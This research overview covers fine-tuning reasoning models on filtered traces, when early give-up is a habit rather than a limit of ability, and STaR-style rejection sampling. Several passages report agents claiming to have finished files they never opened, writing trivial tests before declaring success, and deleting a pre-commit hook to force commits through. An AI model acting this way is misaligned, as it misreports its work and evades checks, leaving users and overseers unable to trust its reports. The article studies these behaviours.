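# Fine-Tuning on Filtered Reasoning Traces to Change How a Model Behaves

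## What is a model learning when it is trained on reasoning traces?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before answering. Fine-tuning on filtered reasoning traces is a method for changing how such a model approaches problems. Developers have a model attempt many problems, discard the attempts that fail some test, and train the model to reproduce the rest. Some use the method to raise scores in mathematics or programming, while others use it to change behavior, such as stopping a model from abandoning hard problems too soon.

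A problem from the arithmetic game Countdown shows how a prompt, a reasoning trace and a final answer fit together. The player combines a few given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) uses the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 with a target of 32. Suppose the rules also require the player to use every number exactly once. The problem and its rules form the prompt, and the model might respond with this reasoning trace: "25 + 3 + 4 makes 32, but that leaves the 30 unused, so the sum breaks the rules. 30 − 25 makes 5, adding 3 makes 8, and 8 × 4 makes 32." The model then writes an end-of-reasoning token, which closes the trace, followed by the final answer, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, which is the part the user receives. The paper calls the check on the first sum verification, and the return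 to an earlier point backtracking.

At every step, the model assigns a probability to the end-of-reasoning token, as it does to every other token in its vocabulary, and the reasoning ends when the model generates it. A different trace for the same problem could end right after the model notices that 30 is unused, with the final answer that no solution exists. That would be an early give-up, in which the model stops, guesses or declares the task infeasible while it still has budget and could have solved the task with more effort.

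### The loss

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a finished text and adjusts its parameters so that each token becomes more probable given the tokens before it. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, set out the standard form, in which the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities and training minimises the negative logarithm of that product. For a prompt $x$, a trace $z$ (with the end-of-reasoning token as its last token) and a final answer $y$, the loss is

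$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $z_{<t}$ for the part of the trace before token $t$. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.25 adds 1.39 to the loss; at 0.5 it adds 0.69. The prompt supplies context and adds nothing.

This formula has no term for whether the answer is right. Training pushes the model towards whatever text the developers give it, so they have to judge quality beforehand, when they choose the texts. Because the probabilities at each position sum to one, making the next word of working more likely also makes the alternatives, taken together, less likely. One of those alternatives is the end-of-reasoning token. In the Countdown trace, this matters just after the first sum fails, where training on a trace that carries on makes stopping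 less probable. A long trace may hold thousands of tokens but only a handful of such positions.

### Knowledge, format and policy

Developers use this procedure for quite different purposes. The first is to add knowledge or skill that the model lacks. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) tested a base model (one not yet trained as an assistant) on multiplying two five-digit numbers in base 7 within a token limit. The model solved 0.2% of the problems. After training on 4,480 worked solutions from a solver program, it solved 66.3% of problems it had not seen.

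Another aim is to teach format. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a loss on only the two special tokens that open and close the trace. This loss teaches the model to separate its reasoning from its answer, but does not directly train the content of either.

The third aim is to change the behavioural policy, meaning how likely the model is to act one way or another in a situation, as distinct from what it is able to do. In Sheikh's main experiment, the same base model trained on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. It opened a reasoning block in 39% of its answers before training and in all of them afterwards. When Sheikh opened the block for it, the model solved 94.7% of the test problems before training and about 95% after. Training had changed when the model reasoned, which shows that policy can change on its own. The experiment leaves open whether ability sometimes changes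 too, because the model's initial score left little room for improvement.

Such a change can still raise scores. In a rough calibration with one attempt per problem, Sheikh's untrained model solved 88% of problems at the second-highest difficulty level when the block was opened for it, and 71% when it could answer in any way. Training that only makes the model open the block every time could close that gap.

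The same arithmetic applies to giving up. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of problems, and its first approach succeeds in 40. In the other 60, it tries a second approach only 12 times and succeeds in 6, so it scores 46%. If it tried a second approach in all 60 and still succeeded half the time, it would score 70%, although neither approach had become more reliable. This assumes that the abandoned problems are no harder than the ones the model pursued. If they are harder, the gain shrinks or disappears.

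Several experiments suggest that the procedure in a reasoning trace matters more than the facts. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 correct traces, and its average over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 56.7% to 66.3%. Training on traces that all ended in wrong answers still raised it to 63.1%, but training on correct traces with their steps shuffled left it at 56.1%. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on Countdown traces, which contain trial and error but almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic. One 14-billion-parameter model rose from 77.8% to 91.5% on a set of competition problems. A larger but weaker base model gained less than a point, presumably because it knew too little mathematics for a search procedure to help much.

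*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. It tested hybrids in which a base model wrote the text, and signals from its reasoning-trained counterpart determined when to nudge it into a given kind of step, such as checking a result. If reasoning training teaches only timing, the hybrid should perform almost as well as the trained model. The hybrid recovered about 76% of the difference in accuracy between the base and trained models when the trained model came from reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it had been fine-tuned on a stronger model's traces. This suggests that those traces had taught new ways of reasoning, though Venhoff and colleagues allow that their nudges may have captured the second group's reasoning badly. Neither group had been fine-tuned on its own filtered successes, so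 Sheikh's result is more relevant to that method.

### Who writes the traces

The source of the traces therefore matters. Traces can be on-policy, meaning that the model being trained (the student) wrote them, or teacher-written, meaning that another model did, usually a stronger one. Teacher-written traces can contain reasoning steps that the student would never have found, but they also create a mismatch between training and use. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the student learns to predict each token from the teacher's earlier words but in use has to continue from its own, so small deviations compound over a long trace.

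The mismatch can lower a model's performance. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on programming traces from a much larger one, and its score on one coding benchmark fell from 55.1% to 41.3%. When Qwen3-8B was trained instead on its own traces, with the larger model choosing the best of five attempts, it scored 54.6%. The paper attributes the drop to style. Training on traces in which the larger model wrote the programming parts and Qwen3-8B wrote the connecting phrases raised the score to 62.9%. The paper counts words such as "wait" and "but" as style, which is awkward for anyone who wants to change policy, because those words often mark where a trace backtracks.

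Some traces are closer to the model's own writing than others. Chandra and colleagues compared correct solutions written by humans with traces from a larger model, usually of the same family. A two-billion-parameter model reached 17% on competition mathematics after training on the human solutions and as much as 23% after training on the machine-written ones. The machine-written traces also started with a lower loss, meaning that the small model already assigned them a higher probability. On-policy traces are the natural choice for a developer who only wants to shift a policy, because they disturb the rest of the model least. But their benefit is limited, as Huang and colleagues found that training a model on its own best attempts did not improve it.

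### Filters and difficulty

An outcome filter keeps a trace only if its final answer is correct. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, state exactly what such a filter aims at when the traces are on-policy. Let $v$ be 1 for a correct output $o$ and 0 for an incorrect one. The target is

$$p^*(o \mid x) = \frac{p(o \mid x)\, v(o, x)}{Z_x}$$

where $Z_x$ is the model's chance of answering problem $x$ correctly. If that chance is one in four, every correct output becomes four times as probable as before, every incorrect one drops to zero, and the correct ones keep their proportions to each other. Nothing enters that the model could not already have written.

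A behaviour filter replaces $v$ with a rule about what happens in the trace, such as whether the model gave up. Unlike a correctness filter, this rule rejects a trace in which the model gives up and guesses the right answer, and keeps one in which the model persists but makes a mistake in the last line. Gandhi and colleagues tested how much correctness matters by training a small model on Countdown traces that showed backtracking and verification but ended in wrong answers. After later reinforcement learning, it did as well as a version first trained on correct traces.

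In the example of 100 attempts, an outcome filter would keep 46 traces. Six of them contain a failed first line, and the model carried on in all six, compared with a fifth of such cases before filtering. So the filter selects for persistence even though persistence isn't one of its criteria. But in the other 40 traces the first line didn't fail, so the model had no failure to persist through.

The literature commonly measures a problem's difficulty by its pass rate, the share of the model's own attempts that succeed, so the same problem can be easy for one model and hard for another. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) labels a problem easy if all the sampled attempts succeed, uncertain if some do, and hard if none do. It trains on the uncertain problems and a limited share of easy ones. Filtering by outcome would remove the hard problems anyway, because they have no successful attempts to keep. *What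 is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives that fine-tuning on correct samples, if one could always find them, would maximise the logarithm of the pass rate. On that scale a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%. This objective gives the most weight to problems with low pass rates, but with a finite number of attempts, many of these problems produce no correct trace to train on.

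### Two neighbouring methods

Reinforcement learning also starts from the model's own attempts, but it uses the failures too. With a reward of +1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one, *SRFT* (2025) splits the objective into a part that raises the probability of correct responses, much as fine-tuning does, and a part that lowers the probability of incorrect ones. Filtering removes the second part, so a trace that gives up loses probability only because other traces gain it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that removing this part makes training stable but keeps the model close to the distribution that produced the samples until someone draws new ones.

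Ren and colleagues compared training with and without traces on the same 20,480 mathematics questions. With traces, their 14-billion-parameter model went from 14.7% to 66.0% on a hard competition; with only the written-up solutions and answers, it reached 17.0%. Training without traces can also make a model that already reasons stop doing so. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on chemistry answers without traces. The model stopped writing usable traces on chemistry, though its chemistry score went up. On school mathematics, it still wrote usable traces in 60% of responses, and its accuracy was 80% overall but 98% in the responses with usable traces. Most of the missing accuracy seems to come from the model reasoning less often, rather than from losing the ability to reason.

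### The recipe

The full procedure is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and its best-known early form for reasoning is STaR (2022). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the general pattern as generating candidates, filtering them and fine-tuning on the best with the ordinary loss. Work on reasoning traces often adds a mask, which makes four steps.

1. Sample. The developer picks the problems, the model that writes the traces and the number of attempts at each problem. The pass rates that result determine how many traces will show a failure and a recovery.

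2. Filter. The rule may concern the outcome, the behaviour or both. The developer also decides how many traces to keep per problem, since easy problems otherwise crowd out the rest.

3. Mask. A loss mask gives each token a weight $m_t$ of one or zero, and the loss becomes $-\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(\cdot)$. A token with weight zero still serves as context for later ones. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) masks wrong first attempts in this way, so that the model learns to correct them without learning to make them. Answer masking gives the final answer zero weight and trains on the trace.

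4. Train. What remains is how long to train and how often to repeat each trace. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, 2,500 traces seen eight times gave 61.7% on the hard competition and 20,000 traces seen once gave 48.0%, for the same number of updates. The developer can stop there, or sample again from the new model and go round once more.

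## Is early give-up a habit or a limit of ability?

Training a model to persist helps only if the model has been giving up on problems it could have solved by continuing. Otherwise, its traces will get longer but its score will stay the same.

### Recognising an early give-up

A model gives up early when it quits with budget left on a task that more effort could have solved. A developer can look for signs of quitting with budget left in a single attempt. The model may end its trace far below the token limit, write that the task is too long or impossible, give an answer that nothing in the trace supports, or finish without trying a single step.

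Agents (models that act through tools over many steps) make this harder because they can report work they have not done. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, received 80 files to check and said it had finished them all after opening only 11. Fu, in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, describes agents that write a few easy tests for their own code, pass them and declare the job done. Fu distinguishes this from cheating because the agent stops too soon but does not exploit a loophole in the grading.

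It is harder to tell whether more effort could have solved the task, since one trace isn't enough to tell how another would have ended. But this condition is needed to separate giving up too early from stopping for good reason. Some puzzles have no solution, others need more tokens than the budget allows, and a model trained to persist may get worse at admitting that it can't solve them. A model can also fail by changing its approach too often, which, unlike giving up early, uses up the budget. Researchers call this underthinking and measure it separately.

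### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known evidence comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Checker Jumping requires swapping two rows of checkers, River Crossing requires ferrying pairs of people under rules about who may be together, and Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks. Solution length grows fastest with size in Tower of Hanoi, where $n$ disks need at least $2^n - 1$ moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

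The paper, which Apple released in June 2025, reports 25 samples per model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to almost zero. The number of thinking tokens (those in the reasoning trace) rose with size at first but began to fall near the collapse, although most runs were well below the limit. The drop in tokens was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

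Shojaee and colleagues interpret falling effort on harder problems as a limit on how far reasoning scales, although it looks like giving up. They also put the solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, and the same happened with Checker Jumping. This suggests that finding a method was not the problem. The test doesn't show whether the cause is habit or limited ability, though, because a model that gives up when a solution needs a thousand moves would do so with or without the algorithm.

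The position of the first mistake is more informative. With ten disks, the models' first wrong move typically came at around move 100, about a tenth of the way through, so those attempts had failed long before they ran out of space for output. However, the analysis included only responses that listed moves in the requested format, which may have excluded outright refusals, the clearest cases of giving up.

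### Output limits, impossible puzzles and missing tools

Critics replied within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the original paper counted these cases as failures. He also calculated that, at about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for a Tower of Hanoi answer with 12 disks but not 13.

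That calculation alone cannot explain the results, because most models' accuracy had already collapsed before nine disks, where the full list takes about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen attributes this to the models misjudging their own limits and stopping sooner than they need to. He cites an output from someone else's replication: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." When he asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. The models could evidently express the method as code, but writing a program doesn't require keeping track of 32,767 moves.

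Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, found similar behaviour in a trace from DeepSeek-R1. Given ten disks, the model worked out that it needed 1,023 moves, wrote that generating them all by hand was impossible and looked for a shortcut. Goedecke concludes that beyond a certain size the experiment no longer tests whether a model can follow the procedure, but whether it can avoid doing so. He also records the best counter-argument, that models failed early on puzzles with short solutions too. River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 moves, so the solution's length does not explain why a model goes wrong at move four.

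A third reply, *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025), tested OpenAI's o4-mini on River Crossing with and without tools. Without tools, the model sometimes called solvable puzzles "logically impossible". When it could run Python code, it solved the same kind of puzzle and also one with 20 pairs and a boat for four. The false claim of impossibility looked like an early give-up, but it came after long, failed searches. Python gave the model a reliable way to search, so its success with code is not evidence that more persistence would have been enough without it.

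In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion because the collapse usually came at smaller sizes.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tried to remove length as a reason for stopping. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. In another version, two copies of the model took turns. They kept using tokens on puzzles they could not solve, often moving the same disks back and forth, which points to a limit of ability. On River Crossing, however, the model solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four.

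A sharp collapse does not need a special explanation, either. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of completing $n$ disks in the fewest moves is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

With $p = 0.99$, the model solves 28% of seven-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and under 1% of nine-disk puzzles. Its first mistake comes at move 100 on average, close to what Shojaee and colleagues saw with ten disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a more careful version of this idea on Tower of Hanoi with shuffled disk labels and found that the accumulation of small random errors fitted the collapse well. A constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed earlier with 12 disks than with ten in the Apple experiments.

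### Puzzles in 2026

Newer models have moved the point of collapse but not eliminated it. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine adjustable puzzles. The models included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, and stronger ones have appeared since. Accuracy still dropped abruptly, often by more than half, past a size that varied by puzzle. Utsho and colleagues argue that accuracy would decline gradually if the models were really reasoning algorithmically, but the formula above gives a steep decline even for a model that follows the algorithm with rare slips. They list traces that end too soon as one of several kinds of failure.

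*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* (2026) reports that two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss 20b and 120b, reached about 95% accuracy on a task adapted from Tower of Hanoi when run at their high-effort setting. Corrupting the models' checks of their own work in the trace made their final answers less accurate, so the answers depended partly on the written reasoning.

These scores combine failed attempts with refusals to attempt. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Lost in Context*. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, all small enough to fit within the token limits, and had a panel of language models read the traces. A failure counted as a give-up if the model abandoned the task while claiming that it lacked the capacity or the tokens. Give-ups made up 73% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 66% for DeepSeek-R1, 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking,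 20% for o4-mini, 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Such large differences suggest that giving up depends on more than the puzzle. Igbinedion and colleagues link it to poor estimates of length. Models that gave up or expressed concern about running out of tokens overestimated their token use by about 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. But the models made these estimates after finishing, so we can't conclude from them that wrong forecasts caused models to give up. Fine-tuning on successful traces without such concerns cut the behaviour by more than half, which also suggests that it is a habit.

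The classification doesn't settle the second part of the definition, because it records only how an attempt failed. A model that declines a 12-disk puzzle might have made a mistake at move 50 if it had tried. Showing that early give-up is a habit requires keeping the task the same and changing only the model's willingness to work on it.

### The pre-commit-hook experiment

An experiment from August 2026 gave the model Qwen-3-Coder-30B a small Python package and asked it to add a marker file, write a pre-commit hook and commit its changes. A pre-commit hook is a script that checks code before it enters the project's history. This one had to run mypy, a program that finds type errors (places where code handles the wrong kind of data), and block the commit if any remained. The prompt also told the model to fix any type errors.

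The package already contained type errors, so a working hook would always block the first attempt to commit. The model could fix the errors and commit, force the commit through with a workaround such as deleting the hook, or quit without committing. The experimenters set the number of errors at 10, 51 or 258 and ran the model 100 times at each level, with a limit of 100 steps per run.

| Type errors | Runs that quit | Quits with no edits | Median steps before quitting | Honest commits | Workaround commits |
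|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 (2%) | 56 | 15 | 25 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 (78%) | 20 | 0 | 33 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 (93%) | 17 | 0 | 22 |

The number of quits rose only moderately, but the share of quitting runs that had tried to repair something fell from nearly all with 10 errors to almost none with 258. With 258 errors, the typical run stopped after 17 of its 100 steps. Workarounds showed no clear trend, though the experiment could only have detected a change of at least about 19 percentage points.

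The experimenters then kept the 258-error task and added a note about grading. One version said that only a clean commit would earn credit, and another promised credit in proportion to the errors fixed. No reward followed in either case. Without a note, 2 runs in 100 had begun a repair and checked it with mypy. The number was 1 in 100 with the all-or-nothing note and 41 in 100 with the partial-credit note, so the change came from the offer of partial credit, not the mention of grading. Workarounds occurred in 12 runs in 100 under both notes.

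This is good evidence that early give-up is a habit. The model, code and tools were the same under both notes, and the model was able to start repairs, since it did so in 41 runs. The runs without edits also suggest a habit, because a model that has reached the limit of its ability normally makes some repair attempts that fail.

The evidence is weaker on whether the model would have succeeded if it had persisted. None of the partial-credit attempts finished. Eighteen runs ran out of steps mid-repair, and the full job would probably not have fitted into 100 steps. One run ended with a single reported error, but it was a syntax error, which stops mypy from checking further, so others may have remained. The quits at 258 errors therefore show that the model refused to start, but don't prove that it gave up too early. At 10 errors, the model could do the task, as 15 honest commits show, but it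 had usually tried before it quit.

There is also no reasoning trace to examine, because Qwen-3-Coder-30B answers without writing one. Its other output is little help. It mentioned grading in 7 of the partial-credit runs and in 19 of the all-or-nothing runs, where it did less work. In one run, it presented the blocked commit as proof that the hook worked. This looks as much like a convenient reading of the task as a judgment that the repairs were too long. A reasoning model might behave differently.

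A case from ordinary use is consistent with this. Nolan reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions in April 2026 and found that the tool ended its reasoning early and chose the easiest action. Anthropic traced the problem to several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. If trying to make a model concise can cause it to stop early, then early stopping depends partly on policy rather than on ability alone.

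### Underthinking and premature confidence

A model can also abandon a promising idea without abandoning the problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call this underthinking. They divided traces into "thoughts", each one line of attack, and asked two other models whether each thought could lead to the correct answer. Their score covers only the $N$ responses that ended in a wrong answer:

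$$\xi = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{c_i}{\ell_i}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $c_i$ is the length up to the end of its first correct thought. If no thought was correct, $c_i = \ell_i$ and the response adds nothing to the score, because the model seems not to have understood the problem. In one example, the first thought was sound and ended at token 411, but the response ran to 7,681 tokens and ended with a guess, which gives a score of 0.946. On a set of 30 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.37 and the smaller QwQ-32B-Preview scored 0.65.

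Counting unused tokens would not detect this failure, because the wrong answers were much longer than the right ones. Wang and colleagues found that over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought, but this is weak evidence of habit by itself, because their judges mistook about 18% of incorrect thoughts for correct ones. If those errors were independent, a response with ten incorrect thoughts would have an 87% chance of having at least one judged correct.

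A better test is to make a model continue with the idea it dropped. In *SmartSwitch*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted thoughts shorter than 100 tokens and found more of them on harder problems. Their system detects words such as "alternatively" and has a separate model score the idea just dropped. If the score is high, the system goes back to that point and inserts a prompt to explore the idea further. On 30 competition problems from 2025, QwQ-32B's score rose from 63.3% to 73.3%, and on the 2024 set its responses became slightly shorter. This suggests that the model could have finished some of the ideas it dropped, though part of the gain may come from the scoring model's judgment, which the reasoning model lacked. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Every score reported with the intervention on these competitions is a whole number of problems out of 30, which is odd for an average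 over 32 responses.

Premature confidence is harder to see because the trace can look complete. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, use the term for a model that settles on an answer early and spends the rest of the trace justifying it. They cut each trace at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and asked the model for its answer at each. The reasoning has contributed if agreement with the final answer grows along the trace, but it has probably changed nothing if the answers agree from the start.

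On common-sense questions, prematurely confident traces contained an average of 0.47 logical flaws, compared with 0.17 for other traces. The difference was much smaller on graduate-level science, at 2.78 compared with 2.50. A model may answer early because it knows the answer, but Gai and colleagues found early confidence more often in larger models and on harder tasks, where an early guess is less likely to be right. A behaviour filter that checks only for quitting would keep prematurely confident traces.

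### Tests that separate habit from limit

The easiest way to test whether early give-up is a habit is to change the prompt. If adding a sentence about partial credit gets a model to work on a task it had not been attempting, the model already had the ability to begin. If the added sentence has no effect, that is weaker evidence of a limit of ability, because a model may ignore one prompt and respond to another. The test should measure solved tasks, since extra attempts can all fail.

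A developer can also force the model to continue by blocking the end-of-reasoning token or by sending an agent back to work whenever it declares itself finished. Fu reports that a crude loop of this kind reduces early stopping in practice. But the extra text does not always contain more reasoning. Gai and colleagues describe a small model that had learned through reinforcement learning to skip its working on Countdown. When asked to write out its thinking, it solved 59% of the problems, while a version that had kept its working solved 98%.

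Repeated sampling shows whether a model can solve a problem at all. When Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 with no randomness, it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18% of them, so a single deterministic run would have put the limit too low. A small sample can also put the limit too low, because a model that solves a puzzle 5% of the time will fail all 25 attempts in 28% of experiments. Even when some attempts succeed, they may have started better than the ones that gave up, so they don't show how often the others would have succeeded if they had continued.

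Combining forced continuation with repeated sampling avoids that problem. The developer cuts each trace just before the model gave up, prevents it from stopping there, and samples many continuations within the original budget. The share that reach a correct answer estimates how often more effort could have solved the task, the part of the definition that a single trace cannot show. A fair comparison would give the same number of extra tokens to fresh attempts, because continuing a trace that has gone badly wrong may be harder than starting over.

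## How are traces selected, and what does the selection teach?

When a model gives up early out of habit, it still persists in some of its attempts, and training on those should make it persist more often. Most developers, however, use a simpler rule and keep every trace that ends in the right answer. How much this reduces giving up depends on how much giving up lowers the model's chance of solving the training problems.

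### STaR and its successors

Most later methods follow the pattern of *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). *STaR* started with the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples to put in the prompt. Each round went as follows.

1. The model wrote one trace and answer per question, always choosing the likeliest next token (greedy decoding).
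2. For each question it got wrong, the model saw the correct answer as a hint and tried again.
3. Zelikman and colleagues discarded every trace that ended in a wrong answer. They deleted the hint from the prompts of the rest, so that the model seemed to have solved those questions unaided.
4. They fine-tuned the original GPT-J on what remained, and the resulting model wrote the traces for the next round.

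They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising. The hint keeps the loop from stalling on questions the model never solves. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, accuracy was 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt, 68.8% after training without hints and 72.5% after training with them. On school mathematics, the hints raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

Many later versions drop the hint. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) switched it off for mathematics because it lowered performance. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports from preliminary experiments that models shown the answer often write faulty reasoning and then state the answer anyway. Hinted traces also seem a poor way to teach persistence, because a model that can see the answer will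 probably try few approaches that fail, so its traces will contain few recoveries.

The name rejection-sampling fine-tuning comes from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They first fine-tuned Llama models on solutions to school mathematics problems, then sampled 100 attempts per problem. They dropped attempts with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation, using Python to check the calculations. From the rest, they kept one attempt for each distinct list of equations, added these to the original solutions and fine-tuned the base model on the combined set.

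A single round raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% and the 13-billion model's from 43.0% to 49.1%, but left the 33-billion model at about 54.5%. The largest model was correct most often, in 89 of 100 attempts, but its correct attempts contained only 2.8 different solutions per problem, compared with 5.3 for the smallest model. Removing duplicate solutions made little difference to accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues pooled solutions from several models, the smallest model reached 49.3%. So extra correct traces helped mainly when they showed a different way to reach the answer.

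Later versions combined the two designs, sampling many attempts per problem and repeating the round. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) ran three rounds with 16 attempts per problem in each. It also used the failures, which the earlier methods discard, to train a second model, a verifier, that ranks finished attempts. Using the verifier to select among 64 attempts improved accuracy by 4 to 17 percentage points over earlier methods. But a verifier doesn't change how the first model writes attempts. If that model usually gives up, it will give up just as often, though the verifier can select an attempt in which it didn't.

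Developers also differ on whether each round should restart from the original model, as in STaR, or continue from the latest one. When Koh and colleagues compared the two, continuing raised average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0%.

### What newer pipelines add

Developers now rarely run any of these algorithms alone, but they still use the loop as one stage of larger pipelines. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that search for and combine information, describes supervised fine-tuning as a common warm-up before reinforcement learning. The traces come either from a stronger model's successes or from the model's own successes over several rounds. According to Koh and colleagues, the developers of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 both included such a stage.

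*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to fix bugs in software projects, using traces from two other models that made 3 to 12 attempts at each task. Its main additions are to the filter, which dropped attempts that failed the tests, contained malformed commands, or exceeded 80,000 tokens or 100 turns. The filter also dropped every task on which all attempts succeeded or all failed. On one collection of synthetic tasks, these rules cut 18,398 successful attempts to 2,462.

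The length limit was there to stop the training hardware from running out of memory, and it removed only about 5% of the successes. But removing them could be a significant loss for teaching persistence, because the longest successes are likely to include those in which the agent recovered from the most failures.

Other filters judge the quality of the trace itself. The s1 reasoning dataset contains 1,000 examples, chosen from 59,000 candidate problems for quality and variety. Huang and colleagues had a larger model pick the best attempt at each problem. Such judgments can catch bad reasoning that an answer check misses, but they also select for the judge's biases.

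For problems without an answer key, Zelikman and colleagues suggested treating the answer that most attempts reach as correct. This works when mistakes are scattered over many answers, but giving up may lead many attempts to the same wrong answer. If most attempts at a solvable puzzle declare it impossible, the filter treats "impossible" as the correct answer and keeps only those attempts.

### Conditioning on success

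For all these variations, the basic outcome filter has a precise effect. The attempts that survive it are random draws from the target that Kruszewski and colleagues define, the model's own distribution conditioned on success. In symbols, $p^* = p_0 v / Z_x$, where $p_0$ is the model's distribution before training, $v$ marks correct outputs and $Z_x$ is the pass rate. Their average loss under a model with parameters $\theta$ is

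$$-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p_\theta(o \mid x)] = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ does not depend on $\theta$, so training changes only the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This term measures how far the model's distribution is from $p^*$ and is zero only when the two are equal. Ordinary fine-tuning on the kept attempts therefore moves the model's distribution towards $p^*$. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* gives the same account of STaR and two of its successors, and Yao and colleagues derive the same target by treating the trace as a hidden variable between problem and answer.

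Removing duplicate solutions, as Yuan and colleagues did, changes the training target, because a correct solution that the model produces once in 100 attempts then counts as much as one it produces 50 times.

The link to reinforcement learning comes from the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. The pass rate is $Z_x(\theta) = \sum_o p_\theta(o \mid x)\, v$, and because $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$, its gradient is $\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[v \nabla \log p_\theta]$. This is the policy gradient, the basic update of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. At the first training step, where $p_\theta$ still equals $p_0$, fine-tuning on the kept attempts gives

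$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\nabla \log p_\theta] = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[v\,\nabla \log p_\theta] = \frac{\nabla Z_x}{Z_x}$$

So on a single problem, the two methods initially change the model in the same direction. Zelikman and colleagues had already described STaR as an approximation to a policy gradient in which the filter discards the terms with zero reward.

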